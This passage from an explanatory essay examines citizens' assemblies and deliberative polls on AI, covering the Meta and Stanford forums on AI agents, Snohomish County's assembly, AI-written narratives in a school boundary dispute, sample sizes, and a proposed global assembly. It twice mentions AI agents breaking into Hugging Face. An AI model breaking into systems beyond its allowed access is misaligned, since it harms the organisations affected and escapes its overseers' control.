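In the same month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as collaborators. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing for balance, and some answered participants' questions.

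Participants were happy for agents to do routine, low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent protected their privacy and had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the forum a possible blueprint for more collaboration, but doesn't name a product that Meta changed because of it. The companies may have used participants' answers in ways they haven't announced. They planned a second forum with more partners, so they evidently found the first one useful in some way.

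Meta also sponsored an earlier poll on chatbots, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that opinions changed significantly, and that people who had used chatbots ended up closer in their views to people who hadn't. Arnesen, Tai and Serban write in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier research shows deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about AI.

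People who deliberated about AI tended to warm to it, while the recruits in *GM Nation?* became more worried about GM crops, so deliberation doesn't automatically favour new technology. But the AI exercises mostly concerned chatbots, assistants and public services, and becoming more comfortable with an assistant that books flights doesn't show how someone feels about superintelligence.

#### Snohomish County

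News stories about local officials using ChatGPT prompted Snohomish County, north of Seattle, to ask what rules its staff should follow when they use AI. Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, reports that 29 randomly selected residents met in the spring of 2026 and wrote proposals. They worked for about 40 hours over three weekends, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for citizen participation.

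The residents did not oppose AI, but they wanted people to remain responsible for decisions about rights and benefits, the county to disclose which systems it uses, and every new use to start as a pilot. Al Hleileh, who runs a technology company and spoke to them, was used to officials asking about buying software, but the residents asked him what happens to their data if the vendor is sold and whether they would ever learn that an algorithm had influenced a decision about them.

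Unlike the Swiss organisers, those in Snohomish had a decision-maker ready to consider the results. Before the first meeting, the county council agreed to receive the proposals and respond to them, but did not promise to adopt them. It received the final report on 8 July.

### Stories from a school dispute

Personal stories are a normal part of assemblies, and there is some evidence about which kind helps. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a North Carolina school district of about 50,000 students that was redrawing its school attendance boundaries. The boundaries had barely changed in 30 years, and many parents were angry. The researchers used AI to combine residents' comments into 124 short first-person stories, each built from several people's experiences and linked to the original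 comments.

In an experiment, the researchers recruited American parents online and asked each to read four stories, two in favour of changing school boundaries and two against. One group read stories made mostly of experiences, such as what happened to a child at school. Another read stories made mostly of opinions, a third read a mixture, and a fourth read lightly edited comments from real people. Parents rated each story on five-point scales right after reading it. The analysis covers 198 parents, about 50 per group.

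| Average rating (1–5) | Experience-led stories | Opinion-led stories |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the view in the story | 3.72 | 3.29 |
| Trust in the people behind it | 3.64 | 3.26 |

Respect and trust were about 0.4 points higher for experiences than for opinions, and the mixed stories were respected as much as the experiences. But no version did more than another to change parents' positions on school boundaries or to make them think about the community instead of their own family.

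That result is disappointing for a campaigner, but it may be close to ideal for deliberation, because people came away with more respect for those they disagreed with and nobody had steered them toward a conclusion. The groups were small, though, and Overney and colleagues collected the ratings right after participants finished reading. The ratings also don't show that parents who had read about experiences would argue any better in a meeting.

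The stories' narrators also weren't real people. One resident who tried the system in the real dispute objected, "we've just created an avatar parent." When reviewers checked a sample of 20 stories, they judged the links to the original comments correct about 55% of the time, and 12% of visits to the website involved looking at those links. People may therefore have trusted the narrators because of sources they hadn't checked. Most of the research team also worked for the district, as employees or consultants.

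The finding applies better to some AI narratives than to others. A woman wrongly refused a benefit by a faulty program can describe what happened to her, but nobody has lived through a loss of control over superintelligence. An assembly that relied heavily on testimony might therefore give present harms more weight than future ones, regardless of which matter more. It could partly correct for this by hearing from people who have experienced smaller failures, such as the engineers who dealt with the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

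### Are the groups too small?

A deliberative poll meant to estimate what the whole public would think is less precise when it has fewer participants. For a simple random sample of n people who are evenly split, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n). This gives 4 points for 503 people, 7 points for 202 and 15 points for 40. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on regulating automated decisions, with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, whose AI law the poll covered. By the same formula, the margin of error for the Coloradans alone would be about 14 points.

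An assembly needs enough variety among its members for someone to notice what a proposal would do to people like them. If 10% of the population has some relevant experience, a random group of 40 has a 1.5% chance (0.9^40) of including nobody who shares it. If only 1% has the experience, that chance rises to 67%, so organisers should invite such people as witnesses rather than rely on random selection to include them.

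A bigger problem is that people who accept the invitation may differ from those who don't. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 answered the survey and 177 (2.5% of those invited) were willing to give up four days. The organisers corrected for some differences when they chose the final group, in which 37.5% had a degree, compared with 49% of the volunteers. But they couldn't correct for whatever makes some people willing to spend two weekends on AI. People also drop out. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began, so if the later count of 29 is right, more than a quarter left.

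The best way to check whether a deliberation's result depends on who happened to turn up is to put the same question to several separate groups. If they agree, it probably doesn't. Electricity companies in Texas held eight deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, and participants in each became more willing to pay extra for renewable energy. The average share willing to pay rose from 52% to 84%, and the companies went on to invest in wind power. Nobody has yet repeated an AI assembly in this way.

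### Who sets the question, and who listens to the answer?

The sponsor usually decides what a deliberative poll is about. Participants give their considered opinions on a fixed set of options, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, and somebody has to choose those options. The companies' forum asked how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, but not whether companies should be building more capable agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes another pair of polls with Meta, in which 550 Americans and Indians discussed privacy and user controls on wearable devices. A company can reasonably consult people about its products, but presenting their answers as the public's view of AI would be misleading.

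Outside checks on the briefing can help reduce bias in the answers to a question, but not in the choice of question. Letting participants choose the question, as in Switzerland, works better, though they may still miss something important. In the Swiss survey, 63% of respondents were very concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals deals directly with that danger. Perhaps four days with speakers who mostly discussed other matters drew participants' attention elsewhere, or perhaps they couldn't think of anything Switzerland could do about it.

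Since 2019, the German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 people drawn from past citizens' assemblies. They choose the topics of new assemblies and check what parliament does with the results.

Sponsors of citizens' assemblies often ignore the results. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate change in 2020, after President Macron promised to pass them on "without filter". He rejected or weakened many of them, and in 2021 the citizens gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Breaking such a promise could leave people more distrustful than if nobody had asked for their views.

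Public deliberation went better in South Korea. Moon Jae-in won the presidency in 2017 after promising to cancel two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. He then agreed to let a deliberative poll decide, and stopped construction while 471 citizens studied the question. They voted by 59.5% to 40.5% to finish the reactors, and Moon accepted the result. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year.

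In the Korean case and in Cambridge, a body with the power to decide had asked a specific question and was waiting for the answer. The French citizens had a very broad subject, and the president could choose which of their proposals to take up. Few public exercises on AI so far resemble the Korean one. Snohomish comes closest because its council had to respond, but that exercise dealt with the conduct of one county's staff.

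### Can deliberation keep up with AI?

The most serious objection to public deliberation is that it is slow. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes around the world and credits them with building trust and reducing polarisation. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies but accepts that they are slow, expensive and hard to expand. Ireland has used them more successfully than almost any other country, but it still had none on AI in June 2026. A parliamentary committee recommended one that month, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later.

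The deliberation itself is fairly quick. Snohomish went from its first meeting to a final report in a little over two months, the Korean process took about three months, and Cambridge took about seven months from the council's pause to its law. In Korea and Cambridge, the activity under discussion also stopped during the deliberation. An assembly on a new AI model would be much more useful if the developer agreed not to release the model until the assembly had finished. Without such a pause, organisers could ask questions that don't go out of date with each release, such as who should have authority to stop a training run or how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

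#### Using AI to speed it up

AI could save time too. Stanford's online platform already uses an automated moderator, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether this can produce some of the benefits of meeting in person. If it can, thousands of small groups could meet at once. But *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, in which telling them that a process used AI made them less willing to take part and led them to expect worse discussions. Attitudes to AI predicted who was put off. An AI-run assembly on AI could therefore lose many of the people who distrust the technology, and its conclusions would then be more favourable to AI than the public's.

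Replacing the citizens with simulated ones would be faster still, but so far it doesn't work. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents built from the survey answers of real participants in the Korean reactor poll, which debated in groups of six. Among real participants who had taken a side, the share in favour of finishing the reactors rose only from 57% to 59%. In one set of simulated debates, it fell from about 70% to 45%. The agents did no better after debating than after reflecting alone. Even an accurate simulation would lack some of the value of an assembly, because no citizen would have learned anything or have any reason to trust the result.

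#### A global assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone holds their position, but any of them could leave to catch a hare. All of them prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only if he thinks someone else is about to.

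Suppose six developers each choose whether to race or hold back. In this invented example, each gets 10 if all six hold back, 3 if it races, and nothing if it holds back while another races. A developer should hold back if it sees more than a 30% chance that all five others will. If it thinks each rival has an independent 75% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.75^5, or 24%, so it races. If inspections raise its estimate for each rival to 90%, the chance that all five hold back is 59%, so it holds back too.

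The outcome in this example depends on inspections, and an assembly can't inspect a data centre. Landemore and Tang argue that inspectors who are hired by the companies and work to limits the companies set won't reassure a rival or a foreign government. An assembly could set those limits with more legitimacy, but Washington and Beijing would both have to regard it as neutral, and neither has given an assembly that role. The nearest precedent is a Global Assembly of 100 people who met online in 2021 to discuss climate change. It presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit, but no government was obliged to act on it.
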